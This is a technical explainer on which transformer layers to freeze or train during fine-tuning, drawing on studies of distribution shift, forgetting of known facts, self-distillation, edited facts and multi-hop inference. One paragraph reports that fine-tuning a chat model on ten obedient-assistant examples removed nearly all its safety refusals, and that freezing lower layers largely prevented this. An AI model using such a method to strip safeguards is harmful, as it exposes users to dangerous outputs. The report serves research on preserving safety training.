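GLUE tasks require a new kind of answer about ordinary English text, so they are well suited to training the final layers. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that the best layers to train depend on what has changed since the original training. The study adapted image models to small new datasets, training one block of layers at a time and freezing the rest.

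Training only the first block worked best when the images were corrupted, for instance with noise or blur. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs, it reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for training every layer. Training only the last layer worked best when the images stayed the same but the labels changed, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on (93.8% against 85.9%). Training only the middle block worked best when the classes stayed the same but contained different kinds of object, such as different vegetables (81.2% against 79.3%).

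To test the explanation directly, researchers damaged one part of a trained model by adding noise to that part's weights, then trained different parts to repair the damage.

| Part trained | Accuracy with a damaged first block | Accuracy with a damaged last layer |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 37.4% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 91.8% |
| Everything | 87.8% | 91.3% |

A two-layer network shows why the position matters. Suppose the model computes

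$$f(x) = v^{\top}\phi(Bx)$$

where $B$ is the first layer, $v$ is the last, and $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero. If a corruption turns every input $x$ into $Ax$, and $A$ is invertible, the first layer can undo it by changing from $B$ to $BA^{-1}$, since $BA^{-1}Ax = Bx$. Changing $v$ may not help, because the frozen first layer may already have discarded information that the answer depends on.

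Now suppose that the inputs stay the same but every correct output is multiplied by $t$. The last layer only has to change from $v$ to $tv$. Changing the first layer instead may not work. For example, if all the numbers in $v$ are positive, the network can't produce a negative output, whatever $B$ is.

If the last frozen layer of a language model produces the same hidden states for two different inputs, training the layers above it cannot teach the model to tell those inputs apart.

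Image models are an imperfect guide to language models, and most of those in the study were not transformers. The exception was CLIP ViT-B/16. On tissue images from different hospitals, training only its embedding layer gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for training all layers and 87.5% for training the last three. On satellite images from other times and regions, training the last three layers did best, at 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for training all layers.

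The amount of data matters too. Lee, Chen and colleagues used small target datasets, for example fine-tuning a model on 1,000 corrupted images after it was first trained on 50,000 images. Freezing helped partly by limiting overfitting, and the advantage of training only the first block over training the whole model shrank as they added data.

A new task with unusual inputs does not always require training the layers nearest the input. Zhu and colleagues taught their model five skills with images, including identifying birds and reading clocks. Training only the vision encoder, which processes the image first, raised scores on these skills by 9.6 points, while training only the language model raised them by 31.8 points. The images were ordinary ones that the encoder could presumably already process, but the model had to learn a new use for them.

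### New languages and specialist vocabulary

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a corrupted image is text in a language or script that was rare in its training data. The tokeniser tends to split such text into many short pieces, which the lower layers have to combine into a form the rest of the model can use.

In *LLaMAX2*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on translated sentence pairs in two stages, first training the four layers nearest the input and then the fifteen nearest the output. The middle layers and the embeddings stayed frozen throughout. The table shows how well the 8B model translated into five languages before and after fine-tuning, as scored by xComet, an automatic measure of translation quality.

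| Translation into | Qwen3-8B | After two-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 12.5 | 51.0 |
| Bengali | 59.9 | 70.7 |
| Korean | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Chinese | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| Thai | 75.5 | 73.2 |

The largest gain was in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet but which the model could barely translate into before. Translation into Thai, which has its own script, was already fairly good and got slightly worse. How well the model could already translate into a language therefore seems to matter more than the script. Gao and colleagues report that their recipe gave better translations than full fine-tuning or LoRA with the same data. These scores come from both stages together, so they do not show how much the four lower layers contributed.

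On Qwen3-8B, the two-stage recipe takes about 31% more compute than full training for the number of epochs in one stage. The model has 36 layers, so the formula gives about 70% of the compute of full training for the first stage and 61% for the second, and each stage goes through all the data. The recipe improves the result and reduces memory use, since the optimizer never handles more than fifteen layers at once.

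Gao and colleagues froze the middle layers because, in an earlier test where they trained one layer at a time, training a middle layer, especially layer 20, made translation significantly worse. Zhao and colleagues found almost the reverse for maths, where the middle layers were the best to train. The two studies used different models and tasks, so there is no reason to expect one set of layers to suit both.

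There is less evidence on specialist vocabulary, and it points the other way. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) used language models to help choose chemistry experiments. In encoder-only models, LoRA on the top layers consistently beat LoRA on the bottom layers, even though chemical text is full of unusual terms. In two encoder-decoder models, one of them specialised in chemistry, the bottom layers were competitive. The paper's summary also reports better results from the top layers in decoder-only models, but training the bottom layers of Qwen2-7B was numerically unstable, so there was no bottom-layer result to compare.

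If the engineer adds new tokens for unusual vocabulary, such as drug names, their embeddings can't stay frozen. They start untrained, and the model can learn useful ones only if backpropagation reaches the bottom of the model. Training the last quarter of the layers then takes 75% of the compute of full training instead of 50%, and caching the frozen layers' outputs no longer works for examples that contain the new tokens. Training only the new rows of the embedding matrix helps, because prompts without the new tokens then still produce exactly the same hidden states up to the cut-off layer.

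### Choosing layers by measurement

Several methods try to find the right layers without a separate training run for each option. Gu and colleagues proposed one called SEFT, later renamed SALF, which compares the path a model's hidden state takes from layer to layer with a hypothetical, or "virtual", path. It uses the gap between the two to estimate how much the model would gain from fine-tuning each layer, then chooses where training should start based on these estimates.

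Like the quarter rule, SEFT freezes the lower layers and trains the rest, but it uses measurements to set the cut-off. In the runs whose savings Gu and colleagues reported, it trained about half the layers. SEFT can look like the opposite of the quarter rule because, once the hidden state is close to the answer, the layers above have little left to do and might seem like the ones to freeze. The 2024 paper's reversed use of "deeper" can add to this confusion.

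Wu and colleagues froze the deeper half and trained the lower half, but the evidence that this helped is weak. Training the lower half takes 83% of the compute of full training, compared with 67% for training the upper half. Freezing the deeper half also preserves its behaviour less than one might expect, because training earlier weights changes the inputs that the frozen ones receive (Aguilar, 2026, *What Should We Freeze?*).

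Other methods choose layers by gradient size, assuming that layers with large gradients benefit most from training. *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (2025) selects high-gradient layers during training for a task that involves predicting why a writer revised a text. In an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model, the most active layers included 3, 7 and 9, several in the middle, and 29 to 31, a set too scattered to select with a single cut-off between frozen and trained layers.

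Lee, Chen and colleagues tested a related method that gives each group of weights a higher learning rate if its gradients are large relative to the weights. It matched or beat ordinary full training on all seven of their main datasets. But on the images with changed labels, it reached 87.7%, compared with 93.8% for training only the last layer. It also saves no compute, since every layer keeps training.

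The layers with the largest gradients, or those that change most during fine-tuning, are not always the best ones to train. Gao and colleagues measured the largest gradients around layer 20, but training that layer damaged translation the most. Zhao and colleagues found that the final layers of OLMo2 changed most during fine-tuning, yet training only those layers worked badly. Lee and colleagues had cited the same pattern in BERT as a reason to expect that training only the last few layers would be enough.

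*Training-Free Layer Selection for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2025) selects layers without gradients, by comparing how similar their outputs are at the token that summarises the text. Across 15 classification tasks, this method often came within 1–2% of full fine-tuning while training up to 75% fewer weights. This is better than the original quarter rule's 90%, but the quarter rule already worked well on this kind of classification.

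Training each block in a separate run and keeping the block that scored best on held-out data was the simplest and most reliable method in Lee, Chen and colleagues' comparison. A large language model has too many layers to test each one this way, but separate short runs that train the last quarter, the last half and all of the layers would show whether the task needs more than the final layers. Each run should have its own learning rate, and if the task involves an unfamiliar language, one of the runs should include the lowest layers.

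## Freezing layers to protect facts the model already knows

Fine-tuning can make a model wrongly answer questions it used to answer correctly. In controlled tests, much of this damage comes from training on facts the model doesn't know. How much freezing can help depends on whether the damage comes from changes to the layers that would be frozen or to the layers that would still be trained.

### How new facts damage old ones

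In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this damage in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They first had to establish which facts the model knew. One test per fact isn't enough, because a model may answer the same question correctly after one prompt and wrongly after another.

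Their method, SLiCK, tests the model on each question with ten prompts, each containing a different random set of four example questions and answers. For each prompt, it records one answer generated by always picking the most likely next token, and 16 generated with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It then sorts the facts into four categories. The last column gives each category's share of the dataset, EntityQuestions.

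| Category | Most likely answer | Random answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Correct with all ten prompts | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Correct with some prompts | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Correct at least once | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

For example, the fact that Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District is MaybeKnown, because the model gave the right answer after some prompts and "Belmopan" after others.

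Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of the model, each on facts from one category. They tested every copy on HighlyKnown facts that were not in the training data. The table compares accuracy after 50 epochs with accuracy when they stopped training early, at the point where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked.

| Facts in the training data | HighlyKnown test facts, stopped early | HighlyKnown test facts, 50 epochs |
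|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Unknown facts did little harm at first because the model learned them slowly. In mixed training data, the model had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones when training stopped early, usually after 5 to 10 epochs. Accuracy then fell as it learned the rest. The researchers fitted a formula to the accuracy on all test questions:

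$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the training set. If half of the training facts are known and half are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.5% once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. This falls to 36.4% once the model has also learned the unknown facts.

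This suggests that stopping training early or removing unknown facts from the data can protect old facts without freezing any layers. Identifying the unknown facts with SLiCK requires 170 answers per question, but removing them made long training almost harmless. Removing only the unknown facts is best, because with early stopping, training on MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6% accuracy over the whole test set, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts.

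### Training only attention or only feed-forward blocks

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether freezing could prevent the same damage, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They used SLiCK to build three sets of facts for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

- **Known facts:** 8,000 HighlyKnown facts in the training data. Accuracy on these shows whether the model has learned the question format.
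- **New facts:** 8,000 Unknown facts, also in the training data. Accuracy on these shows how much new knowledge the model has acquired.
- **Held-out facts:** HighlyKnown facts that are not in the training data. Accuracy on these shows how well the model has kept its old facts.

When all weights were trained, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. The table shows the results at the end of training.

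| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward blocks only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Freezing attention made almost no difference. Freezing the feed-forward blocks protected the held-out facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. Leaving the new facts out of the data protected the old ones slightly better than freezing the feed-forward blocks did, and the model also learned the format better. Freezing is therefore most useful when the engineer can't tell which facts in the data are new.

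Training only part of each feed-forward block gave results in between. In Qwen2.5, each block has two matrices that expand the vector and one that shrinks it. Training only the expanding matrices taught the model 24.2% of the new facts and left 88.3% of the held-out facts correct. Training only the shrinking matrix taught it 8.6% of the new facts and left 91.8% of the held-out facts correct. ROME edits this shrinking matrix, so a matrix that can hold a new fact after a targeted edit may still learn few facts in ordinary training.

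The result for attention may not hold for larger models. In an appendix on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Kaplan and colleagues say that training all the attention weights still let the models learn enough new facts to cause forgetting. They had to restrict training to one matrix in each attention block, such as the one that produces the output. In the 1.5B model, training the whole attention block had worked as well as training any single matrix.

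Attention-only training updates weights at every depth, so these results don't help in choosing a cut-off layer. The method also saves little compute. If attention holds a third of the layers' weights, the method uses 78% of the compute of full training, according to the general formula.

### Self-distillation

For runs that must also add new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which trains all the weights but penalises the model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. In the main experiment, it worked like this:

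1. Train the model on the known facts for one epoch so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a copy, called the teacher, and keep it fixed.
3. Continue training on the known and new facts together, adding a penalty at each token position for differences from the teacher's predictions.

The quantity that training tries to reduce, averaged over token positions, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{teacher}}/\tau)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)\bigr)$$

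$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training error, and $z$ and $z_{\text{teacher}}$ are the scores that the model and the teacher give to every token in the vocabulary. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two resulting sets of probabilities differ. The researchers set the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, to 1. They set $\tau$ to 0.5, which makes the most likely tokens count for more.

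The model learned 93.4% of the new facts. It still answered 90.8% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 78.0% after ordinary training. In the two larger models, accuracy on held-out facts was about 95% with self-distillation and 85–86% without it.

Limiting changes to the weights worked much less well. Penalizing distance from an earlier version of the weights left 80.9% of the held-out facts correct. LoRA on all modules also gave old facts only modest protection, leaving 83.4% correct at rank 64 and 81.4% at rank 16, while the model learned about 95% of the new facts.

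Self-distillation takes more compute and memory than ordinary training. Running the teacher forwards adds 2 operations per weight per token to the usual 6, which raises the compute by a third. The teacher also takes 2 bytes of memory per weight, or about 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. Because the teacher never changes, a program could run it once and store its predictions. This needn't take much storage, since the method worked equally well in a follow-up test that compared only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position.

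Kaplan and colleagues also tried these methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. They used another language model to judge how often each model's responses were better than reference responses.

| Training | Responses preferred | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| All weights | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |
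| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |

The sample was small, with 229 held-out facts and 200 instructions, and repeated tests of the untrained model gave preference rates from 37.8% to 39.8%. The difference between 50.5% and 52.3% is therefore not meaningful. The roughly six-point gap in factual accuracy between ordinary training and the two protective methods is more convincing, particularly because it matches the main experiment.

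### Why some old facts suffer more than others

Fine-tuning a model on new facts might damage old ones in several ways. The model might learn to guess when it has no stored answer, or it might run out of capacity to store more facts. Learning about one subject might also change the model's predictions for similar subjects.

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact in both cases. After a million facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen from its peak by 39 percentage points with the name-like places and by about 4 with the random identifiers.

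The results fit interference between similar subjects much better than a general habit of guessing or a lack of capacity, either of which would have done similar harm in both cases. Two further tests with 10,000 facts each support this. Replacing one token of each name-like place with random characters reduced the loss from 10.3 to 7.2 points, and replacing two reduced it to 3.8. Fully random identifiers caused a loss of 2.1 points.

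The researchers explain this with a simplified model of memory like the one behind ROME, except that the memory turns each subject's key directly into scores for possible answers. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of answer $y$ for Milan changes by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

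The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, $u_y$ is the output vector for answer $y$, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. If Bergadena and Milan have similar keys, training on Bergadena also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. Training on a random identifier applies the same push, but it affects Milan's answer less because the identifier's key is less similar to Milan's.

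Over many new facts, these pushes add up. The chance of forgetting an old fact then depends on the ratio

$$\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}$$

where $m$ is the lead that the right answer had over its closest rival before training, $S$ is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the new keys, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The smaller this ratio, the more likely the model is to forget the fact. Facts with a small lead should therefore suffer more, and they did. Ordinary training in the main experiment lowered accuracy by about 21 points on held-out MaybeKnown facts and 13 points on HighlyKnown ones, both measured from before fine-tuning. A test that covers only facts the model knows very well will therefore underestimate the damage.

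The theory predicts which facts suffer most but not by how much. The calculation predicts forgetting even though it assumes that the keys stay fixed. If the frozen lower layers produce the keys and the trained layers above them learn the new facts, freezing would keep the keys unchanged. But Bergadena's key would still resemble Milan's, so the trained layers could still confuse the two.

In the real model, ordinary training on name-like places shifted the keys (the hidden states for held-out subjects at layer 14 of 28) by about 11%, measured by the angle between old and new states. With random identifiers or self-distillation, the shift was about 5%. Freezing the embeddings and the first 14 layers would eliminate this shift, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the forgetting that would prevent.

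### Forgetting that retraining can reverse

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model has lost the fact. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use "spurious forgetting" for cases where a model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. They studied this in a 12-layer model that they trained from scratch, so that they knew exactly which facts it had seen:

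1. They trained the model on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, covering six facts about each, such as birthday and employer.
2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about people from this group. This was the old task.
3. They fine-tuned it on the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people. This was the new task.

Within the first 150 steps of training on the new task, accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the facts were gone, the researchers took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on half of the old questions for one epoch, and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. After retraining, the copy from step 150 scored almost 100%, and the copy from the end of training, at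 step 62,500, scored 96%.

A similar pattern appeared when Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight real tasks in turn. One task was to judge the tone of financial discussions. The model scored 71% on it just after learning it, 0% three tasks later, when it had just learned to answer science questions, and 62% after the next task, which was arithmetic. The arithmetic data could hardly have taught the model to judge financial tone, so the ability must have survived.

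Spurious forgetting gets worse with more new material. It was mild when each task added 20 or 200 new people, but more pronounced with 2,000. A few dozen new facts may therefore cause little forgetting even without protection.

### Freezing the lower layers

Freezing the embeddings and lower layers reduced spurious forgetting more than any other method Zheng and colleagues tried that didn't use old data. The table shows accuracy after training on the new task.

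| Method | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Best other method without old data | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the first 7 of 12 layers | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Mixing in a stored 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

The best alternative method subtracts part of the weight changes made early in training on the new task. A stronger setting raised its score on the old task to 30.8% but lowered its score on the new task to 95.8%.

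Freezing seven layers did not lower the final score on the new task, but the model learned more slowly as more layers were frozen. Training for too long also reduced the benefit of freezing. With eight layers frozen, accuracy on the old task was 42.5% when the researchers stopped soon after accuracy on the new task reached 99%, and 39.7% when they trained to the end.

Even with seven layers frozen, the model got more than half of the old questions wrong. Retraining showed that about 96% of the answers could still be recovered after ordinary fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had hidden answers worth 85 percentage points of accuracy. Freezing preserved access to only about 33 of those points. The frozen layers' output for the old questions had not changed, so the remaining errors must come from the five trained layers.

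Mixing old data into the new task worked much better, so anyone who has questions the model already answers correctly should try including some of them before relying on freezing. The lack of old data might also explain why forgetting was so much worse here than in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues. Half of their training data consisted of questions about known facts, which probably gave the model continued practice at answering such questions. The remaining 15-point loss may reflect interference between similar facts, which practising the format can't prevent.

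Zheng and colleagues also tested whether freezing layers preserves safety training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of an absolutely obedient assistant raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from 0% to 99.8%. Freezing the first three layers reduced that share to 79.6%, and freezing the first six reduced it to 1.2%. The experiment measured refusals rather than factual recall, but it shows that freezing a few lower layers can make a large difference. The model with six frozen layers could also have barely learned the ten examples, just as attention-only training preserved old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones.

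### Access to facts and the facts themselves

These results suggest that the lower layers help the model retrieve its facts, whether or not they also store them. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the lower layers, and accuracy collapsed, but retraining on other questions brought the answers back. The changes must have disrupted something that many facts share, such as how the model recognises a question or represents a person's name. Freezing the lower layers preserved part of it.

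This agrees with the three steps of recall that Geva and colleagues described. Changing how the lower layers enrich the representation of a subject can prevent later layers from extracting the answer from it. The answer might be stored in any of those later layers, and the model could still fail to retrieve it.

Alternatively, the lower layers may store the facts, and fine-tuning may have shifted their output in a way that brief retraining could correct. For example, adding the same vector to every hidden state could ruin the answers without removing any information. Retraining on some questions would then teach the model to undo the shift for all of them. A model would pass the recovery test in either case, so the test can't distinguish such a shift from a loss of access.

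Zheng and colleagues looked for the source of the damage by comparing the directions in which the weights changed during the old and new tasks. In the first 150 steps of the new task, the directions were much the same as during the old task, which the researchers interpret as undoing the old learning. After that, the weights in the lower layers changed in directions almost perpendicular to those of the old task. The changes in hidden states also seemed to start in the lower layers and spread upwards.

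Their mathematical argument for freezing the lower layers is weaker. They analyse a simplified network of $L$ linear layers in which each matrix has a size (norm) of at most $\delta$ and training changes it by at most $\varepsilon$. The final output then shifts by no more than about

$$L\,\varepsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\lVert X_0\rVert$$

where $X_0$ is the input. Freezing some layers lowers this limit because fewer of them change. But freezing the same number of upper layers would lower it too, as the researchers acknowledge. They favour the lower layers because only those showed the perpendicular changes that the analysis assumes. A direct test would compare freezing the first seven layers with freezing the last seven, and their main comparison doesn't include one.

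A later paper, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), attributes spurious forgetting to a shallow disruption that mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and argues that fine-tuning only the output layers can repair it. On this view, freezing the lower layers protects the model's internal representations while the layers above adapt. Zheng and colleagues instead think the disruption begins in the lower layers. If the shallow-disruption explanation is right, a model fine-tuned with frozen lower layers should still forget but be easy to repair, which would fit the 44% result. An engineer can check this by briefly retraining the final layers on some old questions and testing the model on others.

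### Facts learned before and after freezing

Freezing protects only what the frozen layers already contribute. The appendix to *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* shows how much this matters when a model learns facts in stages. The researchers taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct ten batches of 1,000 facts, one after another, and tested it on all the batches after each one. The table shows how many facts the model could still state.

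| Layers frozen | First batch, after the second | First batch, after the tenth | All ten batches, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 21.2% | 62.5% |
| First 3, after the first batch | 96.2% | 59.3% | 56.3% |
| First 3, from the start | 84.8% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| First 6, from the start | 41.4% | 12.5% | 51.5% |

The model retained far more of the first batch when the researchers trained all its layers on that batch and then froze three of them. Freezing the same three layers before the first batch barely improved retention, and freezing six layers from the start made the model forget the batch faster than it did with no freezing.

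A likely reason is that each batch had to go into the layers that were still training, where the next batch could overwrite it. With more layers frozen, the batches had fewer weights to share. If a model will go through several rounds of fine-tuning, freezing that protects its original facts can make the facts it learns in earlier rounds less durable, so the two may need different cut-off layers.

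However, freezing layers after the first batch did not always help. After learning the second batch, the model remembered 77.9% of the first with one layer frozen and 68.7% with two, both less than with no freezing. It is hard to see why freezing three layers should help so much when freezing two does harm, so the exact number of layers should not guide other runs.

### Facts inserted by editing

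Editing a fact into the model gives a cleaner test of whether freezing protects it, because the researcher knows which layer the edit changed. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned the model on unrelated data. They removed from that data any text that shared important words with the edited facts, so it could neither contradict nor reinforce them.

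Edited facts were less likely to survive fine-tuning than facts the model already knew. In one example, a ROME edit made the model name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The probability of "Apple" was 99.2% after the edit but fell to 4.9% after 1.2 epochs of fine-tuning. The model then favoured "Intel" rather than the correct answer, "Microsoft". In Llama3-8B, 37% of ROME edits survived fine-tuning on instructions, compared with 82% of the model's original facts.

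To test freezing, Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and trained only the layers above a cut-off at layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. More edits survived as the cut-off rose. With the cut-off at layer 40, the model kept about 80% of the edited facts and about 80% of the original ones.

All four cut-offs left the edited weights unchanged, so the failed edits must have been caused by training in later layers. Even training only the last eight layers made the model lose about one edit in five. The cut-off therefore needs to be well above the edited layer, and no cut-off guarantees that an edit will survive.

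Accuracy on the original facts stayed near 80% wherever the cut-off was, and full fine-tuning also left it at about 80%. Accuracy had fallen from 100% when the researchers edited the model, and later training did little further damage. Fine-tuning a model without editing it first gave a similar figure. Some of the facts may have been easy to disturb, since the researchers had included any fact whose right answer led the next most likely one by at least 10 percentage points. Training after the edit caused too little extra forgetting to show whether freezing can prevent it.

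The samples were small, with 50 edited facts and 100 original ones. At a true rate of 80%, chance could move the measured rate by about 11 percentage points either way for the edited facts and 8 for the original ones. The difference between training everything and training only the last few layers is probably real for ROME edits, but small differences between neighbouring cut-offs could easily be due to chance.

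A high cut-off also leaves fewer layers to train, so edits might survive because the model changes less overall. Wen and Zhang partly addressed this with a second test. They edited layer 10 and trained a window of five layers, which they moved up and down the model. The fewest edits survived when the window was centred on layer 10, and more survived when it was further away. Accuracy on the original facts was about the same for every window. If only the number of trained layers mattered, moving the window should not have affected how many edits survived.

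The researchers did not measure how far the weights moved, so they can't rule out that some windows needed larger changes than others. They stopped every run at the same level of performance on the new data, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the weight changes equal. Kaplan and colleagues found that directly penalising weight movement protected the original facts only slightly, which is also evidence against total weight change as a complete explanation.

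Wen and Zhang suggest that the model's original facts are less sensitive to which layers are frozen because pre-training spreads them over many layers, while an edit depends on one. If so, an engineer who knows where an edit is can protect it by freezing well past that layer, but no single layer plays the same role for the original facts. Runs that froze more layers also needed more epochs to perform as well on the new data, so protecting an edit this way can use up some of the compute that freezing saves.

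## Choosing which layers to train when the model must learn new facts

A model can recite a new fact perfectly and still be unable to use it. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that the capital of Andoria, an invented country, is Copperton, and that Copperton is famous for its lions. The model may answer questions about either fact correctly, yet fail to say which animal Andoria's capital is famous for. This is a two-hop question because the model must first work out that the capital is Copperton, which the question doesn't mention, and then recall what Copperton is famous for.

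The choice of layers affects whether the model can use new facts to answer other questions. A model trained only in the last quarter of its layers can learn every fact in its training data and still do badly on questions that depend on those facts. Testing only the facts themselves would miss this failure.

### One new fact, two kinds of inference

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) tested this directly. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b, a 32-layer model, on 20 facts about invented people, then asked it questions that combined each new fact with one it already knew. The new fact was the first step of the inference in one dataset and the second step in the other.

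| | New fact first | New fact second |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the training data | John Doe lives in Tokyo | The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe |
| Fact the model already knew | People in Tokyo speak Japanese | Sensoji temple is in Tokyo |
| Test | What do people in John Doe's city speak? | Who is the mayor of the city with Sensoji temple? |
| Answer | Japanese | John Doe |

To answer the first question, the model has to recognise John Doe, get from John Doe to Tokyo, and get from Tokyo to Japanese. Only the middle step is new. Feng and colleagues sort the parts of the model that do this work into three groups:

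- **Informative components** hold the new fact. They are the attention heads and feed-forward blocks whose weight changes during fine-tuning matter for the answer.
- **Upstream components** process the prompt and give the informative components the right input, in this case a representation of John Doe.
- **Downstream components** turn what the informative components produce (Tokyo) into the answer (Japanese).

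Fine-tuning mainly has to change the informative components. The model must already have the other two from its original training.

To find each group, the researchers gave every component $C$ three scores. $R$ is the log probability of the right answer in the original model. Square brackets show the change made before recalculating $R$, and a prime marks anything taken from the fine-tuned model.

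$$I_C = R[W'_C] - R$$

$$D_C = R[f_C(z'_C, W_C)] - R$$

$$U_C = \bigl(R[W'_{\text{above}}] - R[W'_{\text{above}}, \bar{y}_C]\bigr) - \bigl(R - R[\bar{y}_C]\bigr)$$

The informative score $I_C$ measures how much the answer improves when only this component gets its fine-tuned weights $W'_C$. The downstream score $D_C$ measures the improvement when the component keeps its old weights but receives the input $z'_C$ that it would get in the fine-tuned model. A high $D_C$ means that the component can already use the new information. The upstream score $U_C$ compares how much the answer depends on the component when the layers above have their new weights and when they have their old ones. This dependence is measured by replacing the component's output with an average, $\bar{y}_C$. Recalculating $R$ for every component would be slow, so the researchers approximated the scores with gradients.

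When the new fact came first, the informative components were mainly feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers, at the person's name tokens. The downstream components were in the late layers at the last token. When the new fact came second, the early and middle blocks at the landmark's name became upstream components, and the informative ones were mainly late feed-forward blocks at the last token. Some late attention heads also held part of the new information.

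Feng and colleagues tested what these scores predict by freezing part of the model. They recorded the right answer's rank among the 20 possible answers, counting from 0, so a perfect model averages 0 and random guessing averages 9.5.

| Layers trained | Where John Doe lives | His city's language | Who the mayor is | Mayor of the city with the landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
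| Last 8 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

A common recipe is to train only the last quarter of the layers, which is the last 8 in a 32-layer model. With only those layers trained, the model learned every fact and could name the mayor of the city with the temple, but it was poor at inferring the language of John Doe's city. Training only the first 24 layers had the opposite effect.

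The order of the layers explains this pattern. If the last 8 layers hold the new fact, "Tokyo" appears near the top of the model, too late for other layers to look up its language. In the question about the temple, the lower layers must first identify the city as Tokyo. If they also hold the fact about Tokyo's mayor, the model has already passed those layers by the time it needs that fact.

Training only the last 8 layers gave a better result on the mayor question than training all 32 (0.50 against 1.80), likely because full training puts much of each fact in the lower layers, where the model can't use it for this inference. In a follow-up, the researchers trained every layer and then reset the first 24 to their original weights, which raised the average rank of the answer to where a person lives from 0 to 5.10. Resetting the last 8 instead left it at 0.

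This also helps explain why editing methods can change a fact at many different layers, as Hase and colleagues found. The choice of layer may affect what the model can infer from the edited fact more than whether it can recite it. Feng and colleagues recommend editing a fact at every depth, because nobody knows in advance which inferences the model will have to make. This is also a reason to train layers at every depth.

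The two ways of freezing layers also require very different amounts of compute. By the general formula, training the first 24 layers takes 92% of the compute of full training, while training the last 8 takes 50%. An engineer who wants the first kind of inference therefore saves only 8% of the compute by freezing the last quarter of the layers.

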